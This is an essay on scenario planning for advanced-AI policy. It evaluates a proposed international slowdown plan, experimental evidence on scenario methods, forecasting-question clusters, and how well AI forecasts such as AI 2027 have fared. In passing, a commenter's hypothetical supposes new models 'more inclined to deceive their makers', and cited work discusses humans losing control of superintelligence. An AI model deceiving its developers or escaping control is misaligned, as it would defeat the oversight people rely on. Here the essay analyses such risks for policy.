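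Romeo Dean, another author, has since partly changed his view. Nevin Freeman suggested to him on a podcast that publication might encourage research, because scientists like to publish and companies could attract them by allowing it. According to a comment in the LessWrong thread, Dean found this compelling and said that the essential part of the slowdown has to come from regulation.

Another commenter tested that assumption with a short scenario in which an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a training method, and academics notice that its model seems smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because a computing cluster in the ocean was harming fish. While it negotiates with India, two American companies and several European ones copy the method. A month later, tests suggest that the new models may be more inclined to deceive their makers. The president would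 have to threaten other leaders to get the change reversed, but is busy with a war in the Middle East and a conference on the harm to fish.

The commenter concluded that regulators could slow algorithms by a factor of two at most. The story assumes without argument that the government is incompetent, just as Plan A assumes it is wise. Even so, a few paragraphs were enough to test how well a government could carry out its policy, a question the AI scenario sets leave out.

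The same commenter would rather destroy many of the existing chips and the factories and machines that make new ones, because governments can control physical objects more easily than ideas. Rebuilding the industry would take 10 to 20 years if the agreement failed. An author called this plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but worried about a hidden project with 100,000 chips. Such a project would be tiny beside Plan A's licensed data centres, but without them it might give its owner a decisive lead.

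### What one written future proves

The project compares a scenario to the blueprint and cost estimates that a builder submits with a bid. These documents alone do not win the contract, but the client can reject a builder who cannot produce them. Plan A meets that standard for much of its engineering but not for disputes between governments. Andy Masley, an early reviewer with no firm view on the plan's assumptions, was surprised at how hard it was to find flaws in the conclusions that followed from them.

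The plan's low odds count against it less than they seem to. A story with twelve steps, each 80 per cent likely once the previous ones have happened, has a 7 per cent chance of happening in full. But the plan could still work if the steps that fail have substitutes, so a reader should check which ones do. If Canada refuses to host Chinese data centres, another country might agree, but the plan has no substitute for an American government that wants a deal.

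One scenario also cannot show that Plan A is better than its rivals. A policy stress test would try several policies in several scenarios, and this one covers a single policy in a world where superintelligence is only a few years away. In the British Slow Burn scenario, where progress slows by itself after 2028, the two countries would still pay for the inspections and relocated data centres but gain much less. The project's follow-up, *Additional research for Plan A* (2026), notes that nobody has written out the other plans in nearly as much depth and asks people to do so. Until they do, Plan A will look more flawed than the other plans, which are too short for any mistakes to show.

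The authors and Friedman do agree that governments could pay for verification research now. Friedman reports that, by the project's own assessment, many of the necessary systems do not exist and important parts of the work have not started or are behind schedule. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion. The same devices could also support the limited inspections that Friedman prefers, so governments can start on them before anyone knows whether China would sign.

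## Whether scenario planning improves judgement and decisions

A weather forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain on a hundred days can check those forecasts by counting the wet days. Nobody can check a scenario this way, because its writers never claimed that it would happen. Judging the decisions that follow from it is not much easier, because luck also affects how they turn out.

Much of the evidence therefore consists of stories about companies that used the method and did well. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* credits one scenario at the American delivery company UPS with persuading managers to invest in retail shops. The scenario described a deregulated, globalised market quite unlike the one UPS faced in 2001, but nobody knows what the managers would have done without it. In *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention*,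 Hodgkinson and Healey call such success stories extremely weak as science, because they don't show where the method fails.

Comparisons between companies give limited evidence of whether scenario planning works. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis reported in 2001 that firms using scenario planning grew faster and earned higher profits. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, point out that stronger firms may be more likely to use it. Suppose that the method has no effect, that half of all firms are strong, and that 60 per cent of the strong firms and 20 per cent of the weak ones use it. Three quarters of the users will then be strong firms, against one third of the non-users, so a survey would find higher profits among users even though the method had not caused them.

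Experiments avoid this problem because researchers decide who uses the method. Scholars have written so much about scenario planning that Cordova-Pozo and Rouwette published a review of existing reviews in 2023, covering the types of scenario planning and their effects. Yet Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, found that experiments were extremely rare. They cite a count of 23 ways to build scenarios, few of which anyone has tested.

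### What scenarios do to confidence

Most people are too sure of their estimates. When they give a range they are 90 per cent certain contains the right answer, the answer falls outside it much more often than one time in ten. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker, an American management scholar, tested whether scenarios could reduce this overconfidence. He asked business students to estimate quantities that mattered to a problem of their own choosing, such as a company's market share, and to give a range around each estimate. The students gave wider ranges after working with scenarios.

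Schoemaker had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges because he asked twice. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) used one in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* and got the opposite result. Their psychology students made forecasts spanning five decades of things such as the world's population and the murder rate in Chicago, and those who had used scenarios were more confident than those who had not. Schoemaker's business students also knew more about what they were forecasting than the psychology students did, since they had picked familiar subjects.

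People may also read a scenario differently when they see it beside another. In the experiments in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people who saw a scenario together with its opposite made more extreme forecasts from it, and were more confident in them, than people who saw it alone. If the same happens in a policy workshop, a group scoring options in Take-Off will give more extreme scores after reading Slow Burn.

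### Why a good story seems likely

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades collecting political experts' predictions, reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that experts who worked through scenarios gave the futures in them higher probabilities. The total for a set of futures, only one of which could happen, then came to more than 100 per cent. The open-minded experts, who were otherwise the better forecasters, were the most susceptible because they could imagine more ways for each scenario to come true.

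Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a serious AI-assisted cyberattack on hospitals in the next two years. She thinks the chance of parliament passing a licensing law would be 60 per cent after an attack and 10 per cent without one.

- The chance of an attack followed by a law is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 per cent.
- The chance of a law without an attack is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 per cent.
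- The chance of a law by any route is therefore 20 per cent.

She then reads a scenario in which ransomware closes thirty hospitals, a minister resigns, and parliament passes the law within a week. She finds it so convincing that she gives it a 25 per cent chance. That cannot be right if the law has only a 20 per cent chance of passing by any route, as she estimated earlier, because the scenario includes the law passing. The resignation and the hurried vote make the story easier to believe, but each lowers its probability.

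Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock give the example of people who think a war with China that starts in the Taiwan Strait is more likely than a war with China that starts anywhere. In 1982, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a related habit, the simulation heuristic, in which people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can picture it. A replication by Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, found that the bias, when it occurs, persists even when questions are worded more clearly or ask about numbers of people instead of probabilities.

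The choice between expensive policies often depends on how likely each scenario is, even though planners might say they never ask. In the worked example, the best policy changed once the chance of Take-Off passed about a quarter. A minister who raised her estimate of Take-Off from 15 to 30 per cent after an afternoon spent imagining it would change her vote without having learned anything about AI. She could guard against this by writing down her odds for all five scenarios before reading them, and checking afterwards that her new odds still add up to no more than 100 per cent.

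Schoemaker thought the same bias might make the method useful. People who are too sure of one future would benefit from a story that makes a neglected future seem likelier, since the two errors would partly cancel. Many experts are too sure of their forecasts. In Tetlock's study, events that experts called certain happened only 80 per cent of the time. But some, like the Canadian intelligence analysts, are already too cautious. The two errors also cancel only if they are about the same size, which a planner cannot know in advance.

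The theory has little support so far. Derbyshire and colleagues ran an experiment similar to Schoemaker's but, like Phadnis and colleagues, did not reproduce his result. In a later exchange with Schoemaker, Derbyshire (2023) agreed that the 1993 paper had never directly tested whether the conjunction fallacy had caused his result.

### Experts judging real projects

The earlier experiments all used students. Phadnis and colleagues instead ran three workshops for American transport agencies, which had asked for help in choosing investments for the next 30 years. The participants included owners of freight companies, transport managers and government planners. In the first two workshops, they each judged about 15 proposals, such as roads, railways and ports, recommending for or against each one and saying how sure they were. Each expert then spent the morning on one scenario, assigned at random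 within each type of organisation, and judged the proposals again. After lunch they saw how the proposals had fared in every scenario and judged them a third time.

Seeing all the scenarios did not make the experts more or less confident overall. In the second workshop, their average confidence was 81 per cent both before and after, although they had changed 198 of 285 judgements by switching sides or becoming more or less sure. The changes roughly cancelled out, so average confidence alone would not have shown them.

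The morning session moved experts' judgements towards what suited their own scenario. Of the changes they made, 63 per cent were in a proposal's favour when their group had found it useful in its scenario, and 69 per cent were against it when the group had found it wasteful. Some of this pattern is automatic, because each expert's vote counted towards the group's verdict. But it fits what Tetlock found. An expert who spends a morning on a scenario with busy ports becomes keener on ports, although the exercise has not made that future any likelier. This is a good reason never to brief an official on a single scenario.

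The third workshop had more encouraging results. Twenty-seven experts chose how a federal agency should pay for 13 types of infrastructure, with options ranging from committing to specific projects to setting money aside for each type. They chose specific projects 65 per cent of the time before the exercise and 50 per cent afterwards. Support for one of the more flexible options rose from 12 to 23 per cent. The town also paid to keep a choice open when it built wide foundations, so this shift may be the most useful effect anyone has measured.

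The evidence is still weak. The agencies wanted advice from everybody they had invited, so there was no control group, and some experts would probably have changed their answers if asked again without scenarios. The questionnaire also identified the more flexible options, which may have revealed the answer the researchers hoped for. Nobody knows whether the flexible choices were better, because flexibility costs money and half of the roads may have been needed whatever happened.

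### Whether decisions get better

In an experiment with 252 graduate management students, Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, found that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, for example as a 70 per cent chance of success or a 30 per cent chance of failure. It also improved the quality of the students' decisions more than traditional strategy tools did, but the students rated that quality themselves, and people tend to think well of decisions they have worked hard on.

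A game with a known right answer avoids this difficulty. In a laboratory study, *Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024), people ran a simulated business over many rounds. The strategy that worked at first later failed, and players had to switch to succeed. Those who had imagined several futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and therefore more likely to adopt the winning one. This is the best evidence that scenarios can improve a decision as well as change it. But because the game rewarded switching, the study can't show whether scenarios also lead people to abandon plans that work. Testing that would require a second version in which the old strategy stays best.

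Scenarios helped less when players had done very well with the old strategy. Similarly, in Phadnis and colleagues' first workshop, experts who had worked on one scenario changed only 36 per cent of the judgements they had been most certain about, but about 70 per cent of the rest. Very certain experts are sometimes right, and someone at the top of a confidence scale can only move down. Still, a chief executive whose strategy has worked for ten years is the person a company most needs to persuade, and probably the hardest to persuade with a one-day exercise.

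Some of the failure may come from what planners ask for. They usually ask for extreme but plausible outcomes, believing that the word "plausible" frees people from thinking about odds. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested the wording on 264 graduates. They gave each person a diagram of the forces affecting British house prices, along with the median price in August 2021, £264,244, and asked for a high and a low figure for a year later. Some were asked for probable figures, some for plausible ones and some for surprising ones.

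| Wording | Average gap between high and low |
|---|---|
| Probable | About £76,000 |
| Plausible | About £91,000 |
| Surprising | About £193,000 |

The gap between "surprising" and "plausible" was about two thirds of a standard deviation, a fairly large effect. On a second topic, deaths from Covid-19, the gap was only 0.29 standard deviations, and the researchers found no detectable difference between "plausible" and "probable". The participants were not experts and worked alone, and a wider range is not necessarily more accurate. But a workshop that asks for plausible futures will probably get the expected future with slightly wider margins, and asking people what would surprise them is just as easy.

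### Attaching forecasting questions to scenarios

Scoblic and Tetlock argue that forecasts are too narrow to guide strategy and scenarios too broad, so planners should combine the two. Forecasting works over short periods. In a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, Tetlock's best volunteers scored 30 per cent better than career CIA analysts who could read secret reports. Scoblic and Tetlock would keep the scenarios and attach several short-range questions to each one. Forecasters would answer these with probabilities, which can later be scored.

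Each question has to pass the clairvoyance test, which means that someone who could see the future would be able to answer it without asking what it meant. "Will China's economy grow by more than ten per cent in 2023?" passes, but "Will China threaten American interests?" does not. The question about growth belongs to a cluster for Triumphant China, one of RAND's four scenarios for 2050. The cluster's other questions were whether China would control a particular island in the South China Sea by the end of 2020, and when its state broadcaster would have a larger weekly audience in Africa than Voice of America.

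Planners can observe a signpost once an event has happened, but a forecast can change earlier. If the odds on all three questions rose together, officials could reconsider their strategy before any of the events occurred. Using several unrelated questions also keeps planners from reading too much into one dramatic event.

Suppose British planners see a 20 per cent chance that the country is heading for Transformation Economy or Take-Off, the two scenarios with the heaviest job losses. They ask forecasters whether unemployment will pass 7 per cent within two years. The planners think this is 70 per cent likely if the country is heading for either scenario and 10 per cent likely otherwise. If *x* is the chance of heading for either one, the chance of passing 7 per cent is 0.7*x* + 0.1(1 − *x*), or 0.1 + 0.6*x*. The planners' 20 per cent therefore implies a 22 per cent chance. If good forecasters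 say 40 per cent, the planners must either raise *x* to 50 per cent or accept that unemployment could rise for reasons unrelated to AI.

This forces a vague belief about the 2030s to agree with a checkable one about the next two years. Its weak point is the two figures in the middle, because nobody will ever score the planners' judgement that high unemployment is seven times as likely on one path as on the other.

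Poorly chosen questions also waste effort. China's economy grew by about 5 per cent in 2023, but this is almost no evidence about 2050, because few people had expected 10 per cent. Forecasters cannot simply answer questions about a later date instead, since Scoblic and Tetlock concede that even the best do little better than chance three to five years ahead. Tetlock had already concluded, in a class published by Edge (2015), that the early warning indicators for a scenario would therefore need updating every year. Someone has to keep a cluster up to date after the report is finished.

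### What has come of the proposal

Six years later, the idea has many advocates but apparently no controlled trial. In *Integrated strategic forecasting*, Anca Agachi and Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen of RAND and Molly Hickman of the forecasting company Metaculus turn it into a procedure they describe as exploratory. Planners break each scenario into drivers and then into observable signals, write questions about the signals, and keep the ones whose answers would be most informative. When a question has a surprising answer, they revisit the scenario. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) propose adding something similar to intelligence analysts' existing techniques.

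Forecasters have also tried themed sets of questions on AI. For *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, worked with Metaculus to put questions to professional forecasters, mostly about the next five years. One was whether the United States or China would have built a neural network into its nuclear command systems before 2028, judging by what the public knows in 2038. The delay is sensible because governments keep such things secret. But a planner cannot use a question as a signpost if the answer may take ten years to emerge, and many of the most important questions about advanced AI concern secrets held by governments and laboratories.

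RAND ran the programme that could most easily have tested the idea, a public forecasting platform that began at Georgetown University. Over seven seasons, 3,433 people made 200,901 forecasts. The programme has closed, and its archive records the most accurate forecasters and the outcomes of 298 scored questions. However, forecasts must also be used if they are to improve decisions. fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking*, a proposal from a group that wants to reform American foreign policy-making, cites a study which found that policymakers essentially ignored the forecasts from the intelligence agencies' tournament and a similar effort.

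A useful trial would therefore have to measure choices as well as accuracy. Researchers could give some teams of officials a set of scenarios, give others the same scenarios with forecasting questions attached, and ask all of them to choose among the same policies. They could repeat the exercise a year later, once some of the questions had resolved, and see which teams revised their choice and whether they had a good reason. Such trials are becoming cheaper to run because language models can now write and resolve large numbers of these questions.

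### Signs an outsider can check

Until somebody runs such trials, a journalist or member of parliament handed a scenario report can only look for signs that it had an effect, above all whether a plan changed. The Californian water agency rewrote its plan after learning which conditions would make it fail, whereas British banks broadly kept to their existing climate plans in every scenario the Bank of England gave them. An unchanged plan may still be a good one, but its owners should be able to name the scenario that came closest to making it fail and explain why they accepted that risk.

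Claims that an exercise changed minds are easy to make afterwards, but Phadnis and colleagues show a simple way to check them. Each participant writes down a recommendation before seeing any scenario and again at the end. The organisation can then publish both sets of answers. If they are identical, the exercise at best informed participants without changing their recommendations. Written reasons matter too, since Poudyal observes that outsiders find the usual workshops hard to reproduce or audit.

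An outsider can also look for a signpost with a number, a date and a person responsible for it. "We will monitor developments in AI" would fail the clairvoyance test, because no event could show whether it had happened. "The ministry will review the licence threshold if a model trained below it matches a licensed one in the regulator's tests" would pass, once the regulator has specified the tests.

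The last thing to check is whether anyone later reviewed the plan. The Environment Agency did, and moved two of its deadlines for the Thames. Most exercises leave no record of a review, and even a good monitoring system can lose the organisation that runs it. RAND's forecasting platform published 409 questions, of which 111 have no score. If a government's plan had depended on one of those 111, someone else would have had to take over monitoring it.

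*Scenario planning interventions in organizations* compares a scenario exercise that succeeded with one that failed, and finds that interviewing participants beforehand helps to show how receptive an organisation will be. The warning signs are managers who defend a failing strategy, put off a hard choice or pass it to somebody else. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but a minister who finds these signs in the interviews should probably deal with them before paying for an exercise, because a set of scenarios gives such managers another reason to wait.

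## What disagreement about advanced AI does to the method

Most experiments on scenario planning used subjects such as freight and house prices, where people disagree about what will happen but largely agree about what could. Experts on advanced AI also disagree about what could happen, so planners have difficulty even before they write any scenarios.

### Which futures belong in the set

Sarma and colleagues at RAND trace the experts' disagreement about AGI to three questions.

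| Question | One view | Opposing view | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will larger versions of today's systems reach AGI? | Yes, because more computing power has improved AI predictably over a very wide range | No, because today's systems lack something that size cannot supply, such as an understanding of cause and effect | How models that cost $10 billion or more to train handle unfamiliar tasks |
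| How fast will AGI change the economy? | Fast, because very capable AI could solve its own problems of adoption | Slowly, because laws, habits and physical infrastructure delay every technology | Perhaps only the arrival of far more capable AI |
| How fast will AI improve once it can do AI research? | Years of progress could fit into months or weeks | Progress will stay gradual, or shortages of hardware, data or ideas will limit it | The share of AI research that AI does, which mostly only the companies know |

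Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares two forecasts. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* predicts AGI in 2027 but does not define it. A panel of experts and strong forecasters gives a median forecast of 2050, and defines AGI as AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90 per cent of non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of a person. Without a definition for the first forecast, nobody can tell how far the two conflict. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often still reach very different conclusions.

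On the second question, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slow change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which Sarma and colleagues cite, they argue that earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to transform the economy and that AI faces similar obstacles, including regulation, the cost of reorganising firms, and public opposition. They also argue that practical barriers limit how much a dangerous capability helps attackers.

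Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, begin from almost the opposite belief. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI, and expect that if companies build superintelligence soon, people will by default lose control of it and probably die out. They describe four scenarios. In Off Switch and Halt, countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development and then use them. In US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide. In Light-Touch, companies carry on much as they do now. In Threat of Sabotage, countries hold back one another's AI by threatening to sabotage it.

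| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These scenarios are mostly different policies tried in the same future, one in which superintelligence is close. AI doesn't level off or spread as slowly as electricity did in any of them, so nobody can use the set to find out when a halt would be a mistake. A set that Narayanan and Kapoor found realistic might leave out futures in which superintelligence is close. The halt's low risk ratings also assume that countries achieve it, although Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" among its drawbacks.

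Leaving a future out of the scenario set has the same effect as giving it zero probability. In the worked example with three AI policies, transparency rules average 6.0 without the Take-Off scenario, and the compute limit averages 3.75. In Take-Off alone, the compute limit scores 9 and transparency rules score 2. An argument about which futures are plausible can therefore decide which policy comes out ahead before anyone scores the policies.

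The best reply is to include the disputed future and ask how likely it must be before the choice changes. In the worked example, that threshold was a probability of about a quarter. Someone who thinks Take-Off is impossible and someone who expects it can both use the threshold without changing their minds. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners already prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is.

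This works less well when the stakes are enormous. Suppose a safeguard costs £1bn and would certainly prevent a disaster costing £10 trillion. It is worth buying if the chance of the disaster is at least 1 in 10,000, but nobody can say whether the true figure is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can defend almost any precaution in this way, while the harm from too much caution, such as research that never gets done, is hard to measure.

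Planners can then ask what else the safeguard is good for. Barnett and Scher argue that the ability to monitor and stop AI development would also help against terrorism and international instability, so people who doubt the extinction risk should want it too. A sceptic might still think it too expensive or intrusive. But if planners score the ability to stop development separately from an actual halt, the sceptic can support the first and reject the second.

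### Scenarios that go out of date

The Government Office for Science had to replace its 2023 AI scenarios within three years. To make the June 2026 set last longer, officials described what AI would do in 2030 without tying the scenarios to particular models. At the lowest capability score, AI in 2030 supports scientific discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". It does well-defined tasks about as well as a competent human assistant.

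Within three months, both descriptions appeared to understate what AI could do. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by its agents, that resolves the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the system can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days.

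The officials have a partial defence. Even their slowest scenarios have AI beating experts in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics. People chose the problem. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's agents still rarely do high-level planning. Slow Burn could therefore still be right about jobs and adoption, but its account of what AI can do needs revising.

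The error makes some policies look safer than they are. A research-security rule that relies on AI needing a scientist to direct it would pass in two of the five scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, because both make the same assumption, which has already weakened.

More frequent editions would help, but even annual ones may be too slow. Sarma and colleagues note that the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 needed two updates before the end of that year. Officials could also name an event that would rule out each scenario. For example, they might agree to withdraw or rewrite Slow Burn once an AI system has chosen a research question, run the experiments and made an important discovery without a person directing it. A department could then stop using the scenario without waiting for the next edition.

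### The record of AI forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. The public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting political events, underestimated it the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months.

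Todd expected faster progress than most, but still underestimated it. Todd predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. AI reached 94 per cent in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent.

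Other scorecards are more mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecasts were mostly close, except on a cybersecurity test, where they were 20 points too low. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four misses among five settled predictions, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site chooses the most prominent predictions, so its count is a poor measure of forecasters in general, but it is a fair reason to be cautious about predictions that make headlines.

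Respondents were also overconfident. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, asked them for ranges that they were 90 per cent certain would contain the answer. On a question about how well AI would do in a programming contest, their ranges were so narrow that no result could have fallen within more than half of them.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is unusually easy to grade because its authors included dates and numbers.

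| What *AI 2027* predicted | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85 per cent on a standard coding test by mid-2025 | 74.5 per cent |
| Annual revenue of $18 billion for the leading company in 2025 | About $20 billion, at OpenAI |
| A company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Annual revenue of $38 billion for the largest company in September 2026 | About $65 billion, at Anthropic |
| AI agents that few people use as personal assistants in mid-2025 | Largely correct |

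Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, graded their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). In February 2026 they estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised this to about 75 per cent. Todd puts it at 70 to 90 per cent, which makes *AI 2027* one of the more accurate forecasts. The result depends on the averaging method, since averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories they fall into raises the February figure to 75 per cent.

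Small differences in the pace of AI progress matter a lot for policy. In the story, AI takes over coding at the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year, 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65 per cent of that pace, these milestones would come after 32 and 51 months, in late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75 per cent, superintelligence would arrive in December 2028, about seven months sooner. If parliament had started work in early 2026 on a licensing law that takes three years to pass, the law would arrive after superintelligence at the faster of these two paces and a few months before it at the slower.

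Forecasts of the later events have been less stable. Kokotajlo moved his date from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its earlier rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If METR is right, the acceleration is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes Lifland, who moved his median date for an AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027, and Kokotajlo, who concluded that the explosion in AI ability would come in 2027 after all. A plan that followed the team's central forecast would have changed course twice in about a year.

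Anthropic has also warned investors that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress, Mowshowitz reports in *AI #193*. The warning appears in the papers it filed before selling shares to the public, and the definition is the threshold in its safety policy that it had revised in the summer.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam disputes forecasts of imminent superintelligence. He argues that the forecasts rely on tidy test problems, while data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter pieces of real work. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could finish 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. METR and Naam measure different things at different companies, so both could be right.

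Todd found a similar split. Most forecasters underestimated how fast AI's test scores would rise, but correctly expected that AI would not yet have had a large effect on GDP or employment. This is good evidence for varying AI's abilities and its economic effects separately in scenarios, as planners would have to do if they took Narayanan and Kapoor seriously.

Nobody can yet judge the accuracy of the parts of *AI 2027* that matter most to a government. In the story, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Washington brings AI companies under its influence early in 2027 and China steals the leading American model. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast gives some reason for caution about such events. He described the next few years of AI remarkably well, but American limits on chip exports came well over a year earlier than he expected, and the rise in AI propaganda he predicted did not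 appear. A good record of forecasting technology is only modest evidence that someone can forecast how governments and voters will respond to it.

### Rules without a tested model

The Colorado River's managers could simulate a proposed rule because engineers had a model of the river. To predict what a licensing law would do, officials have to connect the law to companies' behaviour, that behaviour to AI's abilities, and those abilities to harm. If they know each of the three links only to within a factor of two, the combined estimate could be eight times too high or too low.

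Sarma and colleagues found no validated model even for the last part of that chain, from what AI can do to how it changes society. The best-known models cover only an earlier part, forecasting when powerful AI will arrive. One of them, Biological Anchors, compares the computing power used to train AI with estimates of what the human brain uses, and those estimates differ by factors of ten or more. A modest change to an assumption can move the predicted date by decades. One person or a small team usually builds such a model, and nobody has systematically tried to reproduce the results.

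The RAND researchers want governments and charities to fund tests of AI forecasts by institutions that do not depend on the AI companies whose future they are predicting. One team would rebuild an influential model from scratch and look for errors. Others would change its assumptions to see which ones most affect the result, build rival models that work differently, and describe futures in which the forecast would fail. Somebody would also publish the main models' assumptions side by side.

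Lifland and Kokotajlo report that a graph they had shared alongside the *AI 2027* scenario contained an error. AI's ability to do long coding tasks was growing at 66 per cent of the pace predicted by the mistaken curve, but 104 per cent of the pace predicted by a corrected one. A minister could have heard that progress was a third slower than forecast or almost exactly as forecast, depending on which curve an adviser used.

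Tests of this kind can improve the date in a scenario, but they cannot supply the scores, because a model of when AI arrives does not include policies such as a licensing law. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how quickly AI would advance under each of two policies. Nobody can check the forecast for the policy the government rejects, so the answers will remain weaker evidence than the results of a river model. Governments could test the first link in the chain more directly. If one country requires companies to report incidents and a similar country does not, researchers can compare how many incidents come to light and whether companies move their work. That would replace one guess with a measurement, which is probably the most officials can expect for several years.

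### Accepting the scores and choosing differently

Better evidence would still leave some disputes open. Sarma and colleagues note that a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may weigh security against innovation differently.

Suppose a government is considering whether to delay a new generation of AI by a year. In this invented example, its ministers agree that the delay would postpone medical advances that would have saved 10,000 people in the country. They also agree that it would cut the chance of a disaster that kills 3 million people worldwide from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent, which saves 15,000 lives on average.

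- A minister who counts every life equally would choose the delay.
- A minister who counts only citizens would refuse. If the country has 1 per cent of the world's people, the delay saves about 150 of them on average and costs 10,000.
- A minister who counts everybody, but thinks a government should not give up certain lives to reduce an uncertain risk, would also refuse.

More research on the disaster would probably not lead the two ministers to agree. The disaster would have to kill 200 million people to change the second minister's mind at the same odds.

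Planners can find out whether two sides disagree about facts or values by asking both to choose a policy again, assuming the same odds. If a sceptic would choose the same policy as Barnett and Scher at an assumed 5 per cent chance of losing control of AI, they disagree about facts, and evidence may help; otherwise they disagree about values.

| Dispute | Example | How far a scenario table helps |
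|---|---|---|
| Facts | Can a model trained below the licensing limit match a licensed one? | The two sides can agree in advance on a test |
| Incentives | Would companies move their training abroad? | Supporters of the law have to explain why companies would stay |
| Missing powers | Who may order a data centre to shut down? | Officials find the gap whichever side is right about AI |
| Acceptable risk | What chance of disaster justifies a year's delay? | Ministers can see the odds at which their choice changes, but must still decide what they will accept |
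| Who bears the risk | Should patients wait so that others are safer? | Planners can score each group separately, but cannot say whose losses count most |

Scoring each group separately is worth the extra work because an average hides the differences between groups. A policy that scores 7 for companies and 3 for office workers averages 5, as does one that scores 5 for both. Elected politicians should choose between these policies, but planners take that choice away from them by reporting only the average.

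### Scenarios that change the race

AI companies and governments can read AI scenarios and react to them, whereas a town's flood scenarios have no effect on the rain. Sarma and colleagues compare this with Moore's Law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip kept doubling at a steady rate. Chip companies began to plan around it because any firm that fell behind that rate would lose to its rivals, and Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. Optimistic AI forecasts can similarly attract money and researchers, and pessimistic ones can drive them away.

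Readers may also respond in ways the writers did not want. JD Vance, the American vice president, seemed to refer to *AI 2027* while discussing the race with China in a May 2025 interview, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian account of a Guardian article. In one of the story's endings the race leads to human extinction, so the story warns against racing. But a reader who mainly remembers that China steals the American model might conclude that America should go faster. Vance's remark suggests that the scenario reached the White House, but nobody has shown that it changed a decision.

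Before publishing a set of scenarios, its writers could ask what a rival government would do after reading it. They should also expect a successful warning to look like a bad forecast. If governments read *AI 2027*, agree to slow down and avoid the race, its predictions for 2027 will be wrong, and anyone who counts only hits and misses will score them as failures.

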